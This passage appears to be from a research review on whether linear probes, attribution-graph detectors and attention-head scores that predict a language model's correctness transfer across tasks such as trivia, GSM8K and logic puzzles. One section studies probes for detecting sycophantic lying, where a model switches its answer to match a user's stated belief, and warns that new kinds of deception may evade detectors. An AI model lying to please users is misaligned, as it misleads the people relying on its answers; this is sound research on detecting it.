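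GSM8K scores stayed near chance however many trivia questions the probe was trained on. Even using the layer that worked best for GSM8K raised the AUROC to only 0.55–0.68. On the other datasets, about 160 trivia questions were enough for reasonable results, and 2,560 gave the same results as all 48,540.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with an external baseline, a classifier whose only input was another model's numerical summary of the question. For five of the six models, the baseline did better than the probe on TriviaQA itself. The probe did much better on cities, birth years and sums for nearly every model, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain transferable information about the model's knowledge. On GSM8K, the baseline was slightly ahead of the probe for four of the six models, but no method did well.

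They also tested whether a threshold chosen on TriviaQA still worked elsewhere. With that threshold, Ministral 8B's probe classified only 50.0% of the cities cases correctly, despite an AUROC of 0.84. The tests apparently used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would also score 50%. A direction and threshold learned on the cities questions classified 77.4% correctly. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, the AUROC was also 0.84, but accuracy was 52.0% with the trivia threshold and 94.3% with a direction and threshold learned on the sums. The trivia threshold transferred better for Mistral 7B, giving 77.1% on cities, compared with 81.1% for one learned there.

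On GSM8K, the trivia threshold scored between 50.0% and 50.3% for every model, while directions trained on GSM8K scored 65% to 67%. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on GSM8K before the model starts writing, but the trivia direction misses most of it. One possible explanation is that directions learned on different datasets were mostly close to perpendicular in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' comparisons.

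Probes trained on mathematics can find a stronger signal soon after the model begins to reason. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) trained linear probes on 1,500 MATH problems, half of them easy and half hard. After Qwen3-8B had generated four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so part of the overall score comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. These results don't show transfer, but they make it unlikely that the trivia probe failed on GSM8K because mathematics problems produce no early signal.

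### Predicting how often a model will succeed

A model that samples its answers randomly may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore trained linear probes to predict the share of a model's answers to a question that would be correct. They sampled 100 answers to each question and gave the probes the hidden states at the question's last token, averaged over the layers. They measured error with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted share and the actual one, so lower is better. If the probe predicts 0.9 and the model is right 60 times out of 100, the squared difference for that question is 0.3², or 0.09.

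The table gives some of their results for moves between factual questions and mathematics.

| Probe's training data and test | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, tested on GSM8K | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| MATH, tested on GSM8K | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| TriviaQA, tested on GSM8K | 0.138 | 0.241 | 0.027 |
| MATH, tested on MATH | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| GSM8K, tested on MATH | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
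| TriviaQA, tested on MATH | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA, tested on TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| GSM8K, tested on TriviaQA | 0.292 | 0.216 | 0.257 |

Probes moved between the two mathematics sets performed almost as well as before, while those moved between trivia and mathematics usually did much worse. The exception is gpt-oss-20b, whose trivia-trained probe did slightly better on GSM8K than the probe trained on GSM8K itself. Random guesses between 0 and 1 would score about 0.26 to 0.29 on TriviaQA, so the GSM8K-trained probes for Olmo and gpt-oss were hardly any use on that set.

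The Brier score reflects both whether the predictions are at the right level overall and whether they distinguish one question from another. All three models solve at least 93% of GSM8K and 83% of MATH, so a probe can get a good (low) score on either by predicting success nearly every time. For Olmo, the GSM8K-trained probe scored 0.0496 on MATH. Yang and colleagues also asked Olmo how confident it was and adjusted its stated confidence using MATH training data. This method scored almost the same, 0.0501, even though its rank correlation with the actual success rates was only 0.16. The good near-transfer scores in the table may therefore be due in large part to the two benchmarks' similar success rates.

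Conversely, a large difference in success rates can ruin transfer within one domain. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, like TriviaQA, but is so hard that the three models get only 2% to 4% of the answers right. Probes trained on it scored between 0.33 and 0.57 on TriviaQA, which is worse than random guessing for every model. For gpt-oss, the GSM8K-trained probe scored 0.86 on SimpleQA. Predicting the model's average GSM8K success rate of 96% for every question would have scored about the same, so the probe evidently kept predicting success on questions the model almost always got wrong.

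The difference in Qwen3-8B's accuracy between the two datasets doesn't fully explain the trivia-trained probe's poor score on GSM8K. The model was right 60% of the time on TriviaQA and 94% on GSM8K. A constant prediction of 60% would have scored at most 0.17 on GSM8K (lower is better), but the probe scored 0.241, so its predictions must often have moved in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues also trained one probe on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. It did about as well on each dataset as the probe trained on that dataset alone, so a single linear probe can cover facts and mathematics if it is trained on labelled examples of both. But on MATH, which was not in its training data, it did worse than the probe trained only on GSM8K for all three models.

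### Near and far transfer compared

Probes transfer most reliably from one mathematics benchmark to another, though there are failures, such as with QwQ-32B. Results for transfer between different domains conflict. Probes trained on logic rank mathematics answers nearly as well as probes trained on mathematics do, but probes trained on trivia perform close to chance on GSM8K.

The two studies read the hidden states at different times, so their results don't establish that logic is closer to mathematics than facts are. Zhang and colleagues' logic probe is applied to the state after a finished attempt, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe is applied when the model has read only the question. Timing affects accuracy even within one dataset. When Zhang and colleagues trained probes on earlier points in each piece of reasoning on MATH, accuracy a tenth of the way through was 14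 percentage points below its peak of 79%. The type of model also matters, since their probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training in long reasoning, than on the reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B. A fair comparison would train logic and trivia probes on the same model, at the same point in its work.

The form of the answer may matter as much as the subject. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes on seven datasets, grouped into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Performance fell when a probe was moved to another dataset in its group, and fell further when it was moved to another group. Probes with more capacity than a linear probe generally transferred worse. This could partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K-trained probe did so badly on logic, since it was the only nonlinear probe of the four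 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

A transferred probe also has to outperform methods that need no training. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tested five models on trivia, multi-step factual questions, medicine, fact-checking and mathematics. A hidden-state probe moved across domains averaged an AUROC of 0.739. An untrained measure, the average of how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, scored 0.736. An AUROC in the 0.70s on a new domain therefore doesn't by itself show that anything specific about correct reasoning has transferred.

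Every target task in these studies has an answer key, even the free-form trivia questions. Researchers can use the keys to compare each transferred probe with an in-domain score and to measure how often the model is right on the new task, which they need to know to correct a threshold. If the task is writing memos on charging drivers to enter a city, nobody knows beforehand what share of the model's recommendations are sound. Even 16 labels for recalibration would require qualified people to judge 16 memos.

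## Error signatures in circuits and attention heads

The probes described so far read hidden states, which are the results of a model's computation. Some researchers look for errors in the computation itself by tracing which components were active and how they influenced one another. If faulty computations look alike whatever the subject, a detector that recognises them might transfer better than a probe. The evidence is mixed. A detector trained on arithmetic expressions does little better than guessing on word problems, while some components chosen on one logic dataset also work on another.

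### Turning a reasoning step into a graph

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then transforms each token's vector separately. A circuit is a group of such components that together carry out a recognisable computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which looks for signs of reasoning errors in how such components interact.

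They first replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the same input using only a few active units at a time. Each transcoder has 131,072 units, called features, and keeps only the 128 most active ones for any token. Transcoders are meant to produce single features with recognisable meanings, such as multiplication.

Next, they built an attribution graph for each reasoning step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to the others. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates an arrow's weight by multiplying the source's activation by the effect of each unit of activation on the target. If a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit adds 0.5 to the model's score for the word "Multiply", the arrow has a weight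 of 1.5. Because transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly, the graph also has error nodes, which represent the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoders miss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) notes that error nodes are opaque, whereas researchers can inspect features one by one.

Zhao and colleagues then pruned each graph, keeping the nodes and arrows responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. They described the remaining graph with a fixed set of statistics, including:

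- the number of active features and the probability of the likeliest next token;
- how active the features are and which layers they are in;
- how densely the nodes are connected and how short the shortest path is from input to output.

Finally, they trained a gradient-boosted classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong. This kind of classifier is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

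### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhao and colleagues used Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", arithmetic expressions such as 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and the GSM8K word problems. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps. Its last row shows the best of five baselines that use only the model's output probabilities or the raw scores behind them.

| Classifier's training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
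|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best output-based baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

CRV beats every baseline when the training and test problems are of the same kind. Even its best result would mean many false alarms, because errors are rare. About 12 of every 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the errors would flag about 11 of those 12, along with some 366 correct steps.

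CRV also did much better than ordinary probes on hidden states, which scored only 0.53 to 0.56. Those scores are surprisingly low given how well probes have worked on other puzzles. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the probes did best on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything. The probes may have scored low partly because errors were rare, since a linear probe with 4,096 weights had only about 200 wrong Boolean steps to learn from. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that graphs contain more information about errors than hidden states do.

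On unfamiliar tasks, CRV beat the best output-based baseline in only one of six cases, when a classifier trained on arithmetic was tested on Boolean expressions. Transfer in either direction between these two tasks kept a little under half of the in-domain classifier's advantage over guessing. The tasks are similar, since both require the model to simplify a nested expression from the inside out. On GSM8K, the baseline scored 0.626, the arithmetic-trained classifier 0.570, and the Boolean-trained classifier 0.444, which is worse than guessing. The hidden-state probes of Zhang and colleagues kept about three-quarters of their advantage when moved from logic to MATH, but they judged answers rather than single steps.

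The arithmetic-trained classifier failed on GSM8K problems, even though they involve plenty of arithmetic. A step in a word problem can also be wrong because the model took the wrong number from the story or subtracted where it should have added. Bare expressions don't allow these mistakes, so the classifier had no examples of them.

The classifier trained on all three datasets scored 0.706 on GSM8K, only 0.004 higher than the classifier trained on GSM8K alone. GSM8K was part of its training data, so this score doesn't measure transfer. As with Yang and colleagues' joint probe for trivia and GSM8K, one classifier can cover several tasks if it has labelled examples of each. To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues would have had to train on Boolean and arithmetic expressions together and leave GSM8K out. A simple logistic regression on the same graph statistics, trained on GSM8K alone, scored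 0.738.

Error detectors based on attention graphs have also transferred poorly between very different tasks. *TDGNet* (2026) uses these graphs to detect errors in diffusion language models, which revise a whole text repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. When trained on mathematics and tested on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for a method based on directions in hidden-state space.

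### Rare errors and uncertain labels

The Boolean results are imprecise because only 0.2% of the 126,624 Boolean steps are wrong. Of these roughly 250 errors, about 50 were in the test set, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. Chance could easily explain both the arithmetic-trained classifier's lead over the baseline on Boolean expressions (0.616 against 0.588) and the difference between 0.458 and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

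For the two kinds of expression, Zhao and colleagues checked each step in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the step was correct. The original model also wrote out the simplified expression after the step, and a program checked whether its value had changed. They kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes ambiguous cases, which would probably be common in open-ended work.

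GSM8K steps are in ordinary language, so the labels came from the larger model alone. Zhao and colleagues say they reviewed many of these labels by hand, but their agreement figures are for Boolean and arithmetic steps, where people agreed with the judge 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.26, compared with 0.42 between people. Most disagreements were on steps after a first mistake. Zhao and colleagues removed all such steps from their data, so agreement on the remaining steps was probably better.

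The GSM8K labels may also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues cut each trace off after its first wrong step, so the roughly 580 wrong steps in the data come from about 580 different traces. But the model got only about 320 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems wrong. If there was one trace per problem, at least 260 of the traces labeled as containing an error ended in the right answer. The model may have recovered from some of these errors, but the judge may also have marked many correct steps wrong. Mislabeled steps could partly explain the poor transfer to GSM8K, although the classifier trained on the same labels did reach 0.702.

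The graphs also describe the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, which may not behave exactly like the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) checked how often the two versions of other models agreed on the most likely next token, and for the smallest model they agreed 98.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report how the transcoders' training loss fell, which doesn't show how closely the two versions agree. It is also unclear how much transcoders improve the graphs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that graphs built from a model's own neurons captured its computation about as well as graphs built from the type of transcoder Zhao and colleagues used, when both kept similar numbers of active units.

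### Repairing a calculation by changing one feature

Unlike a probe score, an attribution graph lets researchers trace a warning back to particular features and change them. Zhao and colleagues did this for the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 to get 98 when it should first have added 7. It finished with 105 instead of 147.

CRV flagged the faulty step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. Zhao and colleagues returned to the point just before the error, set that feature to zero and let the model continue. It now added 7 to 14 to get 21 and multiplied by 7 to get 147. In another example, they strengthened a multiplication feature. The model had treated the minus sign in −(5 + 4 × 9) as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. With the stronger feature, it multiplied 41 by −1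 and answered −41.

The first repair shows that the feature contributed to that particular error, since changing it changed the step. It is much weaker evidence about CRV's signatures in general, which are statistics of a whole graph. Because the feature is in the last layer, very close to the output, suppressing it may simply have made the model less likely to write "Multiply", leaving "Add", which happened to be right, as the most likely word. The same change would presumably harm a step where multiplication was correct. Zhao and colleagues call the repair a proof of concept, and they report neither a success rate over many errors nor a comparison with changing random features. Causal tests of other signatures have used larger samples.

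### Attention heads that recognise valid conclusions

A simpler approach is to look for a single attention head that distinguishes valid conclusions from invalid ones. For every token, an attention head computes a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key helps determine how much information passes between them. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, used this product as a measure of validity, which they call the QK-score:

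S(answer) = q(answer) · k(statement)

Here q(answer) is the head's query vector for the word "true" or "false", and k(statement) is its key vector for the token that ends the statement. The answer with the higher score is the head's verdict.

Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the heads using ProntoQA-OOD, a set of logic problems about invented categories. In one problem, Polly is an impus, impuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are numpuses, numpuses are zumpuses, and no zumpus is opaque. The statement to judge, that Polly is opaque, is false. They scored every head on 600 such problems and tested the best ones on new problems. This method involves no training, but choosing a head requires labelled examples.

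On new problems of the same kind, the best heads were often more accurate than the full model. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was asked to answer without writing out any reasoning, it was right 63% of the time on problems that required applying the simplest rule ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") five times, compared with 84% for the best head.

To test transfer, Tulchinskii and colleagues selected five heads that had done well on several versions of ProntoQA-OOD and ran them on two other logic datasets. PARARULE Plus has problems such as inferring that Harry is quiet, given that he is strong, strong people are smart and smart people are quiet. Extended Multi-LogiEval has yes-or-no questions about everyday situations, such as whether Michael catches fish if he uses a fishing rod. The table shows accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged over problems of different depths.

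| Source of the verdict | PARARULE Plus | Extended Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 26 | 64% | 52% |
| Layer 22, head 24 | 64% | 59% |
| Layer 25, head 22 | 60% | 50% |
| Layer 21, head 12 | 48% | 64% |
| Layer 22, head 16 | 29% | 51% |
| The model's own answer | 49% | 50% |

Heads 24 and 26 in layer 22 were more accurate than the model's own answers at every depth on both datasets, which is evidence of transfer. But the model's answers were no better than guessing, so they were easy to beat, and head 26 was only about two points ahead on Extended Multi-LogiEval. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, none of the five heads beat the model consistently on both datasets. Its best head on PARARULE Plus was right 76% of the time there, compared with 64% for the model, but only 39% of the time on Extended Multi-LogiEval.

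Some heads are wrong more often than right on a new dataset. DeepSeek's head 16 in layer 22 was among those chosen for doing well on ProntoQA-OOD, but it was right only 29% of the time on PARARULE Plus. Reversing its predictions would raise that to 71%, but knowing to do so requires labels from the new dataset. Choosing the best of the five heads also requires those labels. Picking one at random would give an expected accuracy of about 53% on PARARULE Plus and 55% on Extended Multi-LogiEval for DeepSeek, and 62% and 49% for Qwen.

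The data used to choose the heads also matter. Tulchinskii and colleagues chose DeepSeek's top five heads on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts in ordinary language. Those heads averaged 59% on PARARULE Plus, compared with 49% for the top five chosen on ProntoQA-OOD. Heads chosen on natural-language problems may transfer better than heads chosen on artificial puzzles, but this comparison covers only one model and one test set.

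The model may not rely on these heads. When Tulchinskii and colleagues disabled the ten best heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy on the simplest one-step problems fell from 86.3% to 81.4%. Disabling ten random heads reduced it to 84.7% on average. On one-step problems that used a wider range of rules, disabling the best heads raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) likewise reports that most heads contain information about correctness but only a few can usefully change the output.

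### Whether the results conflict

CRV predicts whether the model has just made a mistake, while the QK-score indicates whether a statement follows from given premises. A model could have an attention head that recognises valid conclusions and still make mistakes whose internal traces differ between arithmetic and word problems.

The two methods were also tested on transfers of different distances. Tulchinskii and colleagues transferred heads from one set of short deductions to another, where each task was to judge a statement by choosing between two answers. The closest equivalent for CRV is the transfer between Boolean and arithmetic expressions, where it kept a little under half of its advantage over guessing. DeepSeek's best transferred heads were 14 points above guessing on PARARULE Plus, while its best heads on ProntoQA-OOD averaged 25 to 41 points above guessing, depending on the rules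 involved. Both methods therefore lose a good deal of their advantage even on short transfers, and the apparent conflict comes mostly from comparing CRV's longest transfer with the QK-score's most successful heads.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found that switching off a single attention head could often correct a model's mistake in a long puzzle, and that different tasks shared some of the responsible heads. They trained a small language model on five tasks involving symbols, arithmetic or code to read the text so far and choose which head to switch off. They then tested it on two new tasks, one on counting objects and one on code. The share of choices that would have corrected the mistake fell from 80% on the original tasks to 53% on the new ones for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 81% to 36% for LLaMA3-8B, but only from 87% to 82% for Qwen3-8B.

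Error signatures might also be similar across tasks that are less like puzzles. Guo, Lin and colleagues (*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, 2026) built attribution graphs for a model answering questions from retrieved documents. On all three of their datasets, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on any single node. This makes transfer between the datasets plausible, but Guo and colleagues trained and tested their detector separately on each one. The questions in all three datasets also have known answers and require combining facts from several passages.

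Neither method would be easy to use on the memo about charging drivers. CRV can produce a graph for any sentence, but Zhao and colleagues consider it far too computationally intensive for routine use. To compute a QK-score, someone would have to break the memo's argument into statements that either follow or don't follow from stated premises. *Think, Align, Select* extends QK-scores to free-form mathematics by using them to choose among answers the model itself generated. That could work for a memo with a few competing recommendations, if experts had judged enough such memos to test the heads against.

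## Shared and task-specific directions in hidden states

When a probe fails on a new task, the hidden states may still contain a signal that both tasks share. They could contain a general direction that separates correct from incorrect in many domains, as well as task-specific directions that each work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain learns a mixture of the two, and the task-specific part can make it fail in other domains. Researchers disagree about how strong the general direction is. If it is strong, a probe trained on several tasks might work on new ones, though the training tasks may have to include more than puzzles.

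### A worked example

Suppose that in each domain the average hidden state for right answers differs from the average for wrong answers by the vector

δ = a·g + b·s

Here *g* is a unit vector shared by all domains. Each domain also has its own unit vector *s*, perpendicular to *g* and to every other domain's *s*. Within each class, hidden states vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let a = 1 and b = 2, so the task-specific part is twice as large as the shared part.

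A difference-of-means probe, like the one that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia, uses the δ of its training domain as its direction *w*. Its success on a test domain depends on d′, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class:

d′ = (w·δ) / (length of w), with δ taken from the test domain

Take a random right answer and a random wrong one. In the same units, the difference between their scores has a normal distribution with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

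AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In-domain, *w*·δ is 1² + 2² = 5 and the length of *w* is √5, so d′ is √5, or 2.24, and the AUROC is Φ(1.58) = 0.94. On another domain, the two task-specific parts are at right angles and contribute nothing to *w*·δ, which is then 1. This lowers d′ to 1/√5, or 0.45, and the AUROC to Φ(0.32) = 0.62. A probe that used *g* alone would have a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76 in every domain.

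Training on eight domains by averaging their eight differences keeps the shared part at full strength but shrinks each task-specific part to 2/8, or 0.25. The length of *w* is then √(1 + 8 × 0.25²), or 1.22. On a ninth domain, d′ is 1/1.22, or 0.82, and the AUROC is 0.72.

| Probe's direction | Test domain | w·δ | Length of w | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain's difference | Same domain | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
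| One domain's difference | Another domain | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Shared direction only | Any domain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Average of eight domains | A ninth domain | 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average of eight domains | One of the eight | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.81 |

The transferred probe scores 0.62 even though its direction includes *g*, because its task-specific part adds only noise on the new domain. Training on more domains reduces that noise, but the AUROC on a new domain cannot exceed 0.76. The last row shows that the same joint probe scores 0.81 on a domain included in its training data but 0.72 on one that wasn't.

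A probe can also do worse than guessing. If the new domain contained the old domain's *s* with its sign reversed, w·δ would be 1 − 4 = −3 and the AUROC would be 0.17. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found an extreme case. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0 because the direction that marked true statements pointed the opposite way for sentences containing "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both, so whether two tasks share a direction can depend on the layer.

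### The case for task-specific directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that hidden-state directions for correctness differ too much between tasks for a single probe to serve them all. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers were right on five sets of factual or reading questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and results for two other models were similar. Probes transferred well between similar sets of factual questions, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but did much worse between most other pairs. Transfer was weakest for the biology questions and the two mathematics sets.

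Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, and above 0.7 for the pair TriviaQA and Natural Questions. However, a cosine well below 0.5 can still indicate considerable overlap. In the worked example, two domains' probes have a cosine of only 0.2, although the direction they share has an AUROC of 0.76. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

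They also trained sparse probes, which give most entries of the hidden state a weight of zero. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of the entries they used. This is weak evidence that the probes rely on different signals, since a sparse probe may use any one of several entries that carry the same information.

In another test, they used labels from the target task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes. This combination still did worse than a probe trained on the target task, so the target's direction must have a part that the others lack. The tasks may still share a direction, as the domains in the worked example do. The same test on that example would give 0.71 for the best combination of six other domains' probes and 0.94 for the target's own probe.

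When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, whichever task they left out. This is the most important result for deployment, and it doesn't depend on how the geometry is interpreted. A classifier that could send different inputs to 16 small networks did no better. They also tried to choose thresholds that would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the unseen task. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method reduced the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the default.

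### The case for a spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and task-specific directions exist side by side, along with directions that some domains share and others don't. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C");
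- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

Logistic-regression probes were trained on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, using hidden states averaged over the tokens of each statement. In-domain AUROC was above 0.95 for all five kinds of statement, and probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

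The same probes failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues first asked the model a multiple-choice science question and recorded its answer, say A. They then asked again, adding that the user had a relevant doctorate and believed the answer was D. They counted a switch to D as a lie. The matching honest case had the same question and biography, but the user favoured A and the model answered A. This failure is relevant to open-ended work, where a model might recommend a traffic charge only because the mayor who asked for the memo already supports it.

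Probes did equally badly on a second set, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on that set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A score below 0.5 is expected because that set's labels reverse literal truth.

Yet when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. A single direction can therefore cover both ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies, even though training on either one alone doesn't find it. The joint probe's success is evidence that a general direction exists, but because its training data included labelled examples of both kinds of lying, it gives little indication of how well the probe would detect a kind it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained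 detector.

To isolate directions of different generality, they trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. After removing 21 directions shared by many or several domains, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in most others.

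Other directions fell between these extremes and were shared by only some domains. When Ying and colleagues erased the information about one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked in their own domains but then transferred to some domains and failed on others. In a model fitted to all these results, most of the signal came from directions that three to six domains share.

Part of the disagreement with Azizian and colleagues comes from the tasks. Four of Ying and colleagues' five kinds of statement followed the same short request, "Please tell me a fact", and all the statements were written in advance. Azizian and colleagues' probes classified answers that the model had generated to questions in various formats. Ying and colleagues' logical statements are also much simpler than puzzles, since some are as short as "99 < 100" and none requires a long deduction. Poulis and colleagues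 found that probes transfer much worse when checking a statement takes several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Truth directions also emerged in later layers for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts. Good transfer from one-line logical statements to ethical ones is therefore only weak evidence that a probe trained on logic-grid puzzles would work on a policy memo.

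Further training can also change which directions are shared, so a transfer result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In the base versions of two Llama models, before their training as chat assistants, probes trained on the ordinary statements detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

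### A better measure of similarity

The ordinary cosine between probes was close to zero for most of Ying and colleagues' pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer, such as definitional and empirical statements. They therefore used a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Here *u* and *v* are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the hidden states vary along each direction. If the hidden states varied equally in all directions, the formula would give the ordinary cosine. In practice, most of the variation is along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 directions, and a probe's weights along the rest hardly affect its scores.

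The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test data. Suppose hidden states had three uncorrelated entries, with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and the probes were u = (1, 3, 0) and v = (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine would be 1/10, or 0.10, because only the first entry has a nonzero weight in both. Their Mahalanobis cosine would be 100/109, or about 0.92, because the first entry accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores.

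Ying and colleagues compared a transferred probe with one trained on the target domain. A linear fit using the Mahalanobis cosine between the two explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine explained 35% of the variation in how much performance fell. Low ordinary cosines are therefore poor evidence that tasks share no direction, although Azizian and colleagues' poor transfer scores still need explaining.

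Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, showed why the relationship is so close to a straight line. If the two classes are equally common, their scores are normally distributed and the best probe separates them very well, the similarity is approximately

d′ / √(4 + d′²)

where d′ is again the transferred probe's separation on the target domain. AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), as before. Both curves flatten at similar rates as d′ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. A similarity of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, and a similarity of 0.5 to about 0.79. The relationship held across 24 datasets and three models, with R² above 0.93 in most conditions, but it was weaker for difference-of-means probes, at 0.79.

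This measure can explain a failed transfer but can't predict one, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the target task. Anyone with enough judged memos to train that probe could test the puzzle-trained probe on them directly.

### Training on several domains

If averaging over domains cancels task-specific parts, probes trained on many datasets should transfer better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large-scale test of this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA items but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, whose three task types were absent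 from the training data. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

Training on more types of task generally improved the results, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One of the unseen task types was summarisation, which is closer to open-ended writing than most tasks used to test probes. Accuracy on summarisation ranged from 64% to 81%, depending on the dataset and the kind of probe. But another language model was asked to write the false summaries, and such deliberate errors may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

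In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found larger gains from fewer datasets. Their probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 AUROC, depending on the model, on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims to verify (FEVER). They then trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on a held-out one.

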